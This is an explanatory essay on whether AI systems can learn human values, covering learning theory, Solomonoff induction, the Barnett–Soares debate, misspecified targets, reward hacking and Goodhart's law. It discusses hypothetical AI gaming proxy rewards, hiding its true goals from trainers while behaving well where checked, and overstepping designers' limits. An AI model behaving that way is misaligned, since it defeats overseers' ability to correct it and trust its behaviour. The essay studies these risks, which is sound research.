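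If people's ratings are exact and the learner chooses the situations well, it needs only one rating for each number it has to learn. Choosing the questions can greatly reduce how many are needed, even under the same assumptions. For example, one learner needed about 460 random nights to find the temperature at which a bedroom is too warm. It could instead ask about a temperature in the middle of the usual range, then halve the remaining range with each question. Seven questions would leave less than 1 per cent of nights in doubt.

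If many of a person's values follow from a few others, as Miriam's wish for a vaccine did, then values have structure of this kind. De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed it because they often represent values with simple utility functions. To see how much this structure might help, suppose a person could value any of a million things for their own sake, and she values 30 of them, each with one of ten strengths. There are then about e⁴⁰⁹ possible sets of basic values. If the learner knows her beliefs, the PAC bound with ε = δ = 0.01 is about 41,000 examples, however many outcomes those values apply to.

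The figure of 30 is invented. De Font-Reaulx's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how many basic values people have. Researchers could test his argument by checking how well a person's answers to some questions predict their answers to very different ones.

Some work on language models supports the idea that the number of underlying concepts matters. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. In one example, a model learns to answer as a risk-averse person would when asked whether it would say things like "I prefer to play it safe". For each personality trait or opinion, the dataset has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't.

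Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, a model will probably learn the right preference for every training example and for most new examples of the same kind. The conditions depend on how similar the responses are in structure and on how many concepts the preferences involve, such as personality traits and political views. With more examples of each concept, the model needs less training to reach a given accuracy.

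Im and Li's guarantee counts a preference as learned if training has moved the model towards the preferred response, even if the model still usually gives the other one. For example, if training raises the probability of the preferred answer, "yes", from 10 to 20 per cent, the preference counts as learned, although the model still answers "no" four times out of five. The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, whereas the ambitious learner would have to predict preferences about very different worlds.

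Nayebi accepts that structure can reduce the data and computation needed, and concludes that alignment is tractable in principle if designers limit the number of objectives and carefully use the structure of each task. But designers have to assume the right structure. Suppose the robot that served the soup had assumed that each feature affects the score separately, so that it had to learn only 41 numbers instead of 821. It sees that soup with nuts is fine for most guests, and that a guest with a nut allergy is fine with most soups. Both features therefore seem harmless, and the robot predicts a perfect score for serving the nut soup to the allergic guest.

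## What a more intelligent learner could and could not work out

Many people answer the sceptical argument by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what people value. Whether they are right depends on what makes the system more intelligent. It might have more data, more computation or a better prior, and these help with different things. The table sorts some earlier examples by what would help.

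| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few observations | Someone has seen the tea drinker choose only ten times | More data of the same kind |
| A rule that is hard to find | The family's rule about the bedroom | More computation, or an easier form for the rule |
| Evidence that leaves out what matters | Pictures that don't show the genocide | Data of a different kind |
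| Explanations that predict the same evidence | The man who slept through his alarm | A prior that favours the right one |
| No settled answer | The man whose morality depends on ghosts | A decision by the man himself |

An unbounded learner is an idealised system with unlimited computation and, in some versions, unlimited data. It could also run experiments that no human researcher could, and so get new kinds of evidence. But neither data nor computation supplies the prior it starts from.

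### Odds that no evidence can change

If two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything a learner observes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by 1 after each observation, so the learner's prior odds never change.

Suppose an observer starts with these probabilities for the three explanations of why the tea drinker picks tea 80 per cent of the time: 0.90 that she likes tea better, 0.09 that she picks it out of habit, and 0.01 that she prefers coffee but tends to pick the worse option. After watching her choose a million drinks, the observer will still assign the same probabilities.

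The same data would quickly rule out an explanation that predicts different choices, such as that she tosses a fair coin. Ten drinks with eight teas would multiply the odds against the coin by 0.0067/0.00098, or about 6.9, and a hundred drinks with eighty teas would multiply them by about 235 million.

A more intelligent observer might think to swap the pots, in case the habit is one of reaching for the left-hand pot, which usually holds the tea. After the swap, a woman who likes tea will still pick it 80 per cent of the time, but a woman with the habit will pick it only 20 per cent of the time. Each cup of tea she picks therefore multiplies the odds of liking over habit by four, so the first raises them from 10 to 40 and the second to 160. A less intelligent observer would have gone on counting drinks without swapping the pots, and would have missed this evidence.

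The swap leaves the odds against the third explanation at 90 to 1, because a woman who wants coffee but reliably picks the worse option would follow the tea to its new place just as a tea lover would. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards covers everything a person would do in every situation, so no experiment on behaviour can separate the two explanations. The observer here happens to have a sensible prior. An observer who began with 0.01 for liking tea and 0.90 for the perverse explanation could run the same experiments just as skilfully and would remain sure that she wants coffee.

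### Why no prior suits every world

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent system could find the right prior by reasoning alone, but it could not simply choose the one that seems most neutral. A learner whose prior favours no pattern over any other learns nothing. Suppose a system records each night whether a woman sleeps with her window open, and gives every possible record of t nights the same probability, 2⁻ᵗ. After 1,000 nights with the window open, its probability that she will open it again is 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹/2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is ½, the same as on the first night.

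To do better in some worlds, a learner has to expect some patterns more than others, and it will then do worse in worlds where those expectations are wrong. This is the shared lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems. Machine learning researchers call these expectations an inductive bias, and a Bayesian learner's inductive bias is its prior.

There is one well-known attempt to get round this. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, some researchers credit Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964 with a satisfactory solution to the whole problem of learning from experience. Solomonoff's idea was to give some weight to every pattern that a computer program could produce. In its simplest version, the learner lists all the computable hypotheses μ₁, μ₂ and so on, each of which gives a probability to every possible record x of the evidence. It then predicts with their weighted average,

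ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x),

where the weights w(i) are positive and add up to at most 1. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescales them. Hypotheses that predict badly soon count for very little.

If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's predictions converge to the right ones with probability 1. A second guarantee holds even for records that no hypothesis fits well. A prediction's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so a confident correct prediction has almost no loss and a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit. Because ξ(x) is never less than w(i)μᵢ(x), the learner's total loss never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than −log₂ w(i) bits. If the hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the hypothesis's, however long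 the record gets.

That makes the mixture the best candidate for a learner that could work out anything, but it learns only to predict evidence. Each μᵢ is only a set of probabilities for observations, so the tea lover and the woman who perversely avoids coffee are the same hypothesis. The mixture would predict the woman's drinks as well as anyone could, but it would not represent which drink she wants.

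### A pattern that the learner must miss

The mixture also has a problem as a predictor, because no computer can run it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning. Putnam required that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can meet both conditions.

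For any computable method of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a computable sequence that the method never converges on. Each term in that sequence is whichever of 0 and 1 the method gives a probability of ½ or less, based on the terms so far. The sequence is computable because producing it takes only the method and this simple rule. The method never converges on it because it never gives the correct next term a probability above ½.

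Laplace's rule of succession says that after k ones in n observations, the probability of another one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). We can build a sequence that the rule predicts badly by always choosing the digit it gives the lower probability, and choosing 1 when the two are equal. The probability of a 1 starts at ½, so the first digit is 1. It then rises to ⅔, so the second digit is 0. That returns it to ½, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A child would spot the pattern, but the rule's log loss is at least 1 bit for every digit. Its designers could add a special check for alternating sequences, but the same method would then produce a different sequence that the improved rule misses.

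Solomonoff's mixture catches every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The obstacle is listing the hypotheses, because some programs eventually stop producing output and no general procedure can identify those that never stop. Leonid Levin's rigorous version of the theory, from the early 1970s, also includes the programs that stop. A computer can then list all the programs and approximate the probability of any record from below, with estimates that never decrease.

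A prediction, however, is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise and fall while both estimates improve. The computer's estimate converges on the right prediction, but the computer cannot calculate how close it is. Anyone using the method would have to stop at some point and accept the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it again. Otherwise, a machine cannot carry out the method.

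Every AI system that anyone could build is a computable predictor, so there are patterns it will never learn, however large it is. An imaginary learner that could complete infinitely long calculations could use Solomonoff's mixture, and the ambitious value learner may be defined as having that power. Even so, such a learner would be universal only for computable patterns. Sterkenburg points out that the diagonal argument applies again at each higher level of computing power, so a learner at any level will miss some patterns that take the same power to produce.

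### The choice of programming language

Solomonoff's weights usually come from the lengths of programs. A universal machine, which can run any program, reads random bits as input. A program of L bits then has a 2⁻ᴸ chance of turning up, so patterns that short programs can produce get more weight. Many people see this as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

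But a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. Suppose one explanation is a program that machine A runs directly but machine B can run only with a 1,000-bit translator, while a rival explanation is a program of the same length on both machines. A learner that uses B then starts with odds for the first explanation over the rival that are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower than those of a learner that uses A. For ordinary facts this may only cause delay, because a thousand observations, each twice as likely under the first explanation, make up the difference. If the two explanations predict the same observations, however, no amount of evidence can make up the difference.

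Defenders of the theory appeal to the invariance theorem, according to which the choice of machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. This constant is the same for every record, but it can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg observes that for any particular record, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it can be anything. Arguing that one machine is more natural than the others would mean arguing for a particular inductive bias, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

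This also weakens the suggestion that AI systems get closer to Solomonoff's ideal as they become more powerful. Any computable predictor, however bad, counts as an approximation of the ideal for some choice of universal machine and limit on its running time. One only has to define the machine so that it runs nothing but that predictor within the limit.

### Learners with good priors

None of this counts against a learner that only has to succeed in the real world. The sequence that defeats a predictor is built around that predictor's own expectations. A teenager who hears what the household robot expects and does the opposite would come close to producing such a sequence, but few people behave that way all their lives.

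A suitable prior makes learning easy. If a robot's designers can narrow a family's habits down to 1,000 possibilities and weight them equally, the robot loses at most about 10 bits compared with one that knew the right answer from the start. The theorems don't rule out finding such a prior, but they do imply that when a learner does well, its prior is part of the reason, so someone should ask what the prior is and when it will fail.

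Sterkenburg discusses a recent study in which Mingard and colleagues set a neural network's parameters at random and looked at which functions it computed. Simple functions, meaning those whose descriptions a standard compression method could shorten, turned up far more often than complicated ones. Much of the world's data is also fairly simple in this sense, which may help explain why neural networks learn so well. Sterkenburg thinks the finding could matter but regards it as the start of an explanation, because we still have to ask which kinds of data a bias towards simple functions suits.

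A network's bias towards simple rules may work well for recognising cats in photographs but badly for learning what people want. In Soares's smiling animatronic case, the simplest rule that fits the examples is the wrong one, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour tend to be degenerate. Designers can compensate by adding assumptions, such as that people usually like what they choose. They can also train the system on the huge body of text in which people explain, praise and regret what they and others have done. Such text gives the system more information, but it doesn't settle how far the system should trust what people write about themselves.

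The rejoinder is partly right, because a more intelligent system would learn more from the same evidence and would know where to look for better evidence. But its intelligence alone would not give it the right assumptions about what counts as a mistake, so those have to come from another source.

### The same limits on dangerous abilities

If there is no universal learner, an AI system can't learn everything about the world or about people. Some arguments about the dangers of AI implicitly assume a universal learner when they treat a superintelligent system as able to work out any fact it needs for its plans, yet they also say it might fail to learn human values. Suppose a vault has an alarm with a red wire and a blue wire. Cutting one disables the alarm and cutting the other sets it off. If the system has no information about how the alarm was wired, and nothing else it knows helps it work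 this out, it has a one in two chance of guessing right, however intelligent it is.

Some researchers go much further and say that machines can't feasibly learn to behave like people at all. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They give her data, free of errors and bias, that pair situations with things people really do in them. She can take as many samples as she has time for and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

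The standard she has to meet is very low. With some probability that isn't negligible, she must find a program, no longer than K bits, that does slightly better than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. If one behaviour in four is human-like, for instance, and the margin is 1/n², a program facing 100-bit situations has to be right 25.01 per cent of the time.

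Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. A 2022 result by Hirahara implies that no fast method can do this. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning, anyone could feed it samples from the source, test the program it produced on fresh samples, and repeat this a reasonable number of times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, there almost certainly isn't one. Her method would therefore give a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, contradicting Hirahara's result.

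They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that any that seem to are "decoys". They add that building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because putting the parts together quickly would also be a fast way to build a mind, which they argue is impossible.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the problem with data that are examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learned from human behaviour might fail on the strange sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns from every source,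 which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also prove that tasks computers can already do are intractable. Every step still applies if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs well over a decade ago. Someone might answer that this success was a fluke, so Guerzhoy gives the easier task of telling images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The argument would imply that this task is intractable too.

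Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's recorded chess moves, for example, have to follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy considers whether some human behaviour might still be as hard to learn as the proof requires. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption. Nobody could learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key, but failing to do so is hardly a fault in a model of human thought. If the data include the person's working, or a published program for the algorithm, prediction may become easy.

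Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, but it leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable. He doesn't claim to show that it is, and he says that nobody has proved its arrival inevitable. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so impressive performance doesn't refute it, and it gives no grounds for predicting that a particular system will fail on situations of the size people encounter.

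If van Rooij and colleagues were right, though, no AI could learn people's values by today's methods, but it couldn't learn to predict people well enough to deceive them either. Anyone who uses the theorem to support step 4 of the sceptical argument therefore has to give up much of the fear that makes step 4 matter.

### Why a limited learner can still do harm

A system could be dangerous without being a universal learner or anything like a human mind. Chess programs have been able to beat every human player for years, but they can't learn a language. A system would only need to be good enough at a few things, such as writing software or persuading people, to cause a disaster in the world as it is.

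The limits on learning also affect values more than abilities, because using an ability usually shows whether it works. A program that tries to break into a computer gets immediate feedback on whether it got in. If its model of the computer was wrong, the attempt fails and it can try something else. A system with a slightly wrong model of what its owner wants may get no such feedback, because its predictions can be accurate and its plans can succeed even when they pursue the wrong goal.

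A café that knows the tea drinker picks tea 80 per cent of the time can order the right stock without knowing whether she enjoys it. An advertiser can learn which of two pictures makes more people buy a product by showing both and counting sales, without finding out whether the buyers were glad. In both cases the evidence fits several explanations, and which one is true matters a great deal to anyone trying to help, even though it makes no difference to the prediction. A system can therefore become very good at predicting and influencing people without reducing the ambiguity in what it knows of their values.

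### What language models have shown

Before large language models, discussions of how well a machine could grasp human values were mostly speculative. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses what people should conclude from GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. Barnett criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked on value learning with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger.

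Some of the institute's best-known examples involved machines that took instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because Mickey's instruction left out the other things he cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett points out that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally does what people mean, and gives sensible answers when they ask whether something would be right or wrong.

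Barnett agrees that Soares and his colleagues never said a superintelligent system would fail to understand people. But they did say it would be hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. A system that merely understands values doesn't provide such a function, since it might lie or keep quiet. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing one, because anybody can describe an outcome to it and read its judgement. He expected that later models, able to take in pictures and sound as well as text, would soon serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement, and he offered to bet on it.

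Soares replied that Barnett had misread him. He had already written in the abstract of his report on value learning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also recalled telling researchers at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. If he had expected the result, it gave him little reason to change his mind.

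His more substantial point is that correct answers to everyday dilemmas are not enough to give a powerful optimiser a target. Suppose Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. A model that says to call an ambulance is right, but Soares thinks such answers contain very little of what the optimiser would need. It would need a concept that stays good even when a system pushes the world as far as possible towards it. He doubts that most people already have such a concept, let alone in a form that one could connect to a machine. What they value about distant and unfamiliar futures depends partly on how they would reflect and settle their inner conflicts, so a list of their present verdicts leaves it out.

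Barnett answered that if ordinary people can pick out what is worth pursuing, GPT-4 can nearly do so too, and asked for something that people could do but models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what a superintelligent machine should aim for, and seeing whether it proposes something indirect, such as pursuing what people would want if they had thought for longer. He expected the upcoming models to fail, but warned that this would test the relevant ability only loosely. He didn't consider value learning especially hard if designers can direct a system to pursue what people would want on reflection. He estimated that at least 80 per cent of the difficulty is in getting a system to pursue any goal its designers choose.

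Barnett and Soares disagree partly because they define human values differently. Barnett means roughly what people say they value when asked, while Soares means what they would endorse after a great deal of thought. Barnett seems right that values in his sense have become easier to specify. Designers no longer need to write a separate term to protect the family cat, because any recent language model can predict that harming it would horrify the family. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to become so good at language so early, before they could match people at science. This matters in practice because designers can use a model's grasp of language while they can still shape what more powerful systems pursue.

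How well a model grasps human values has to be measured, and conversations with a chatbot are a poor way to do it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and had a stronger preference for inaction when a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

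A model's verdicts are hard to use as a target if it says no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", because those answers don't usably rank the two options. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training was the likely source of the models' biases. The fault may therefore lie in what the models have learned to say rather than in what they know about people. Developers have also replaced the models in the study with much stronger ones.

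Developers usually train chatbots with a separate reward model, which scores possible answers in place of human raters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well these models pick the best answer, using new questions from real users instead of ones from existing tests. On average, reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the first version.

Unfamiliar questions don't explain the whole drop, because the format also changed. In the first version, a reward model had to pick the better of two answers, while in the second it mostly has to pick the best of four. If a reward model judges 90 per cent of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it will rank the best answer above all three others only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The change of format could therefore account for most of the fall. The harder task is still a concern for a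 system that uses a reward model to choose among many answers, because the more answers there are, the more likely the reward model is to overrate one of them.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

A model can give excellent answers about right and wrong without those answers governing what it does. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds both less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, much as a decent person's does. He adds that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise systems that plan better than they do.

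Neither consideration is decisive. A model that cares and a model that only predicts what its trainers will approve of behave alike wherever the trainers can check, so good behaviour there hardly changes the odds between them. Those odds depend mainly on the prior, and Barnett's appeal to simplicity states his own prior. Evaluation is easier than production only if the evaluator can see what matters. The woman judging the pictures had an easy task, but she preferred the ones from the world with the genocide because it was hidden from her.

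Training also affects knowledge and goals differently. If a model misunderstands what people mean by a promise, it will make bad predictions about promises, and training will correct the misunderstanding. But a model can understand promises perfectly and still have some other goal, which causes no prediction errors for training to correct. More training of this kind improves the model's understanding without changing its goal, unless the goal shows in its behaviour.

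A system may overstep a limit its designers set because it misread the limit or because it gave something else more weight. Better language skills make only the first kind of failure rarer. Testers can tell the two apart by asking the system beforehand whether the step would be allowed. If it says no and then takes the step anyway, better knowledge of the limit won't prevent the failure.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that giving a system some human-like values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight. It is responding to the hope that a system with mostly alien goals would still care about humans a little, and that this would be enough. Suppose a system has ten units of some resource and its main goal is to build factories, but it has no use for more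 than eight units' worth. If it also has all human values at a tiny weight, it uses the remaining two units to improve people's lives, since nothing else competes for them. If it instead values smiles, it uses the two units on whatever produces smiles with the fewest resources, which may not involve people at all.

The outcome in this example depends almost entirely on the content rather than the weight. The hope therefore depends on how accurately training transfers human values into a system's goals, which nobody can yet measure well. The website asserts that caring in the right way is hard, and the example shows only what would follow if that is true.

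Designers could try to avoid the problem by building knowledge of human values into the system's target. One component would propose plans, a language model would judge them by human standards, and the system would carry out the plan the model rated highest. The model's knowledge of values would then affect what the system did, whether or not the model had goals of its own. But the system would be searching for plans that the model rates highly, and a large enough set of plans will include some that the model rates highly by mistake.

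## How exact the specification has to be

A flawed target may still be good enough. Step 1 of the sceptical argument is that an optimiser may sacrifice whatever its target omits, so the gap described in step 5 matters only if those sacrifices are large. If a nearly right target always gave nearly right results, designers could accept that some part of human values is unlearnable.

An approximate specification is sometimes good enough. Suppose a proxy, a learnable or measurable stand-in for the intended target, scores every possible plan within 3 points of its true value. The plan with the highest proxy score is then at most 6 points worse than the best plan, because the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by at most 3 points and underrate the best one by at most 3. This is true however hard the system searches. But the proxy has to be that accurate for every plan, including plans nobody has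 thought of. A proxy that people have written or trained is usually accurate only for plans like the ones they had in mind.

### Goods that the target leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study targets that omit something people care about. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot gets a target that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

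Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. The reason is the same as for the robot that had ten hours for cooking and safety and spent none on safety.

Whether people end up worse off depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose two goods, a and b, share a budget of 10 units (a + b ≤ 10), and neither can fall below 0. Both start at 2, and the target counts only a. The robot first puts the six spare units into a, then takes the two units that b was using.

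| True value | Start (a = 2, b = 2) | Spare resources used up (8, 2) | End (10, 0) | Best possible (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| √a + √b | 2.83 | 4.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| a × b | 4 | 16 | 0 | 25 |

If the true value is a + b, one good replaces the other perfectly and the omission does no harm. If it is √a + √b, a can partly replace b. The robot does harm by taking the last two units, but people are still better off than when it started. If the true value is a × b, no amount of a makes up for having no b, just as no amount of food makes up for having no air.

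Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation must eventually push true value below a given level, whichever attributes the target includes. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The sum a + b fails this condition because, without floors, an unlimited gain in a could make up for an unlimited loss of b. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The sum √a + √b fails this condition because b cannot fall below 0, where the total is still 3.16. With a × b, people end up worse off than at the start if b can fall below about 0.42.

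The starting point also matters. If both goods had started at 4, √a + √b would have fallen from 4 to 3.16, so a target that helps poorer people can harm people who are already well off.

Diminishing returns on a limited resource can do as much damage as poor substitutes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the example represents by capping the sum of the four squares at 100, so each extra unit of anything takes up more attention than the last. The target includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented starting values, that all four begin at 4 and none can fall below 0. The total rises from 16 to 19.7 while there is attention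 to spare, then falls to 14.1 as the site cuts diversity and well-being to 0 to raise revenue and engagement further.

A learner may overlook a good that nothing can replace. Air is plentiful, so people rarely give anything up for it, and a system that watched only their purchases could conclude that they don't value it. It could find out by asking. But if some values leave no evidence at all, as step 4 claims, nobody could find out whether other goods can replace them, and so how much harm leaving them out would do.

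Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts, which almost always leave something out because covering every case would be impossible or too expensive. People who sign incomplete contracts often plan to renegotiate them or rely on a court to fill the gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI designers should likewise expect a permanent gap between the target and what people want, and design for it.

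### A small error in the wrong place

A target can include everything people care about and still go badly wrong because of one inaccurate number. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Occasionally it reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 for each step it stays. From there it can move to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

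Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is worth 1,000, the stepping stone is worth −1, and a full cycle takes 100 steps, with one at the stepping stone and one at the goal. An agent that keeps going round earns (1,000 − 1)/100, or about 10 a step. Now suppose the designers give the stepping stone a reward of 50 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Going round earns 10.5 a step by this proxy, but staying on the stepping stone earns 50. The agent stays there for ever, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result.

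The error of 51 is about five times what the best policy earns per step, though it is small compared with a reward of 1,000. By the earlier argument about plans, a proxy that is wrong by at most 51 in any state can reduce the agent's reward by up to 102 a step, so the guarantee is useless here.

People easily make this kind of error because they like to see progress. Van Roy cites an experiment in which an agent learned a reward from people's choices between short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there. The people had valued the ladder as a means to the key, but the learning method treated it as valuable in itself.

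### Proxies that can never mislead

Designers might look for a proxy that is incomplete but safe, meaning that improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

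"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot can't randomise which rooms it cleans. Getting the weights slightly wrong can also be safe. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that gives each room 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

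The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often raises its expected proxy score by 0.01 and lowers the expected true reward by 0.01. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

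The result is so strict because expected reward is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. It is the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by that frequency, with later visits counting for less. If an agent can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction, and the two rewards don't rise in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score doesn't prevent this, because there is still room for small adjustments among them.

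With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which fails if the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. A linear reward can then only rise, fall or stay constant along the line, so two rewards that both vary must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

The same paper shows that a correct reward isn't enough if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of the world. The model may rank one policy above another that is actually better. Over large sets of policies, such errors are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value.

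But hackability is a poor measure of danger. The robot with the attic and bedroom proxy will end up cleaning both rooms every day, which is good, and it gains nothing by avoiding the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies the proxy underrates are ones the agent would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects this standard as too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should distinguish a reasonable proxy from one unrelated to the true reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy is safe, but it doesn't show how often an improvement does harm or how much.

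### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that turned away their best applicants to look more selective. A low acceptance rate may have been a sign of a good university until universities began trying to lower it.

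The law can be stated statistically. Let M be a plan's measured score, G its true value and ξ the error, so that

M = G + ξ.

A system that picks the plan with the highest M favours plans with a high true value and plans with a large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of searching harder depends on how common very large errors are. If the true value G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a plan that scores 10 points above average has an expected true value 5 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but more optimisation still increases the expected true value.

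The result is different if very large errors are more common than very large true values. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a fault in the measurement adds between a thousand and a billion points to the scores of one plan in a million. A system that compares a thousand plans will almost certainly pick one worth nearly 10. A system that compares a hundred million will find about a hundred faulty scores and pick the plan with the largest fault, which is worth 5 on average, the same as a plan picked at random.

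*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes benign cases, where optimising the measure keeps helping, from weak cases, where it stops helping, and strong cases, where it does harm. If the measure's errors are independent of true value, optimising can at worst lose the earlier gains, as in the example. A system can do worse than a random plan only if the errors tend to occur with bad outcomes. Pictures that hide a genocide are such errors, because the genocide both lowers the true value and gives the system something to hide. *On Goodhart's law* shows that the loss from such errors can be unlimited.

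Dependence between the goal and the proxy's error doesn't always make matters worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that it doesn't change the kind of effect if extreme values of both are rare enough. To tell which case they are in, designers therefore need to know about the proxy's largest errors, which ordinary tests are unlikely to find.

### Measuring over-optimisation

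In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models with an experimental setup that others still use. A "gold" reward model takes the place of human raters, so researchers can check the true score of any answer without asking people to rate it. They train a proxy on the gold model's judgements, optimise a language model against the proxy, and track both scores.

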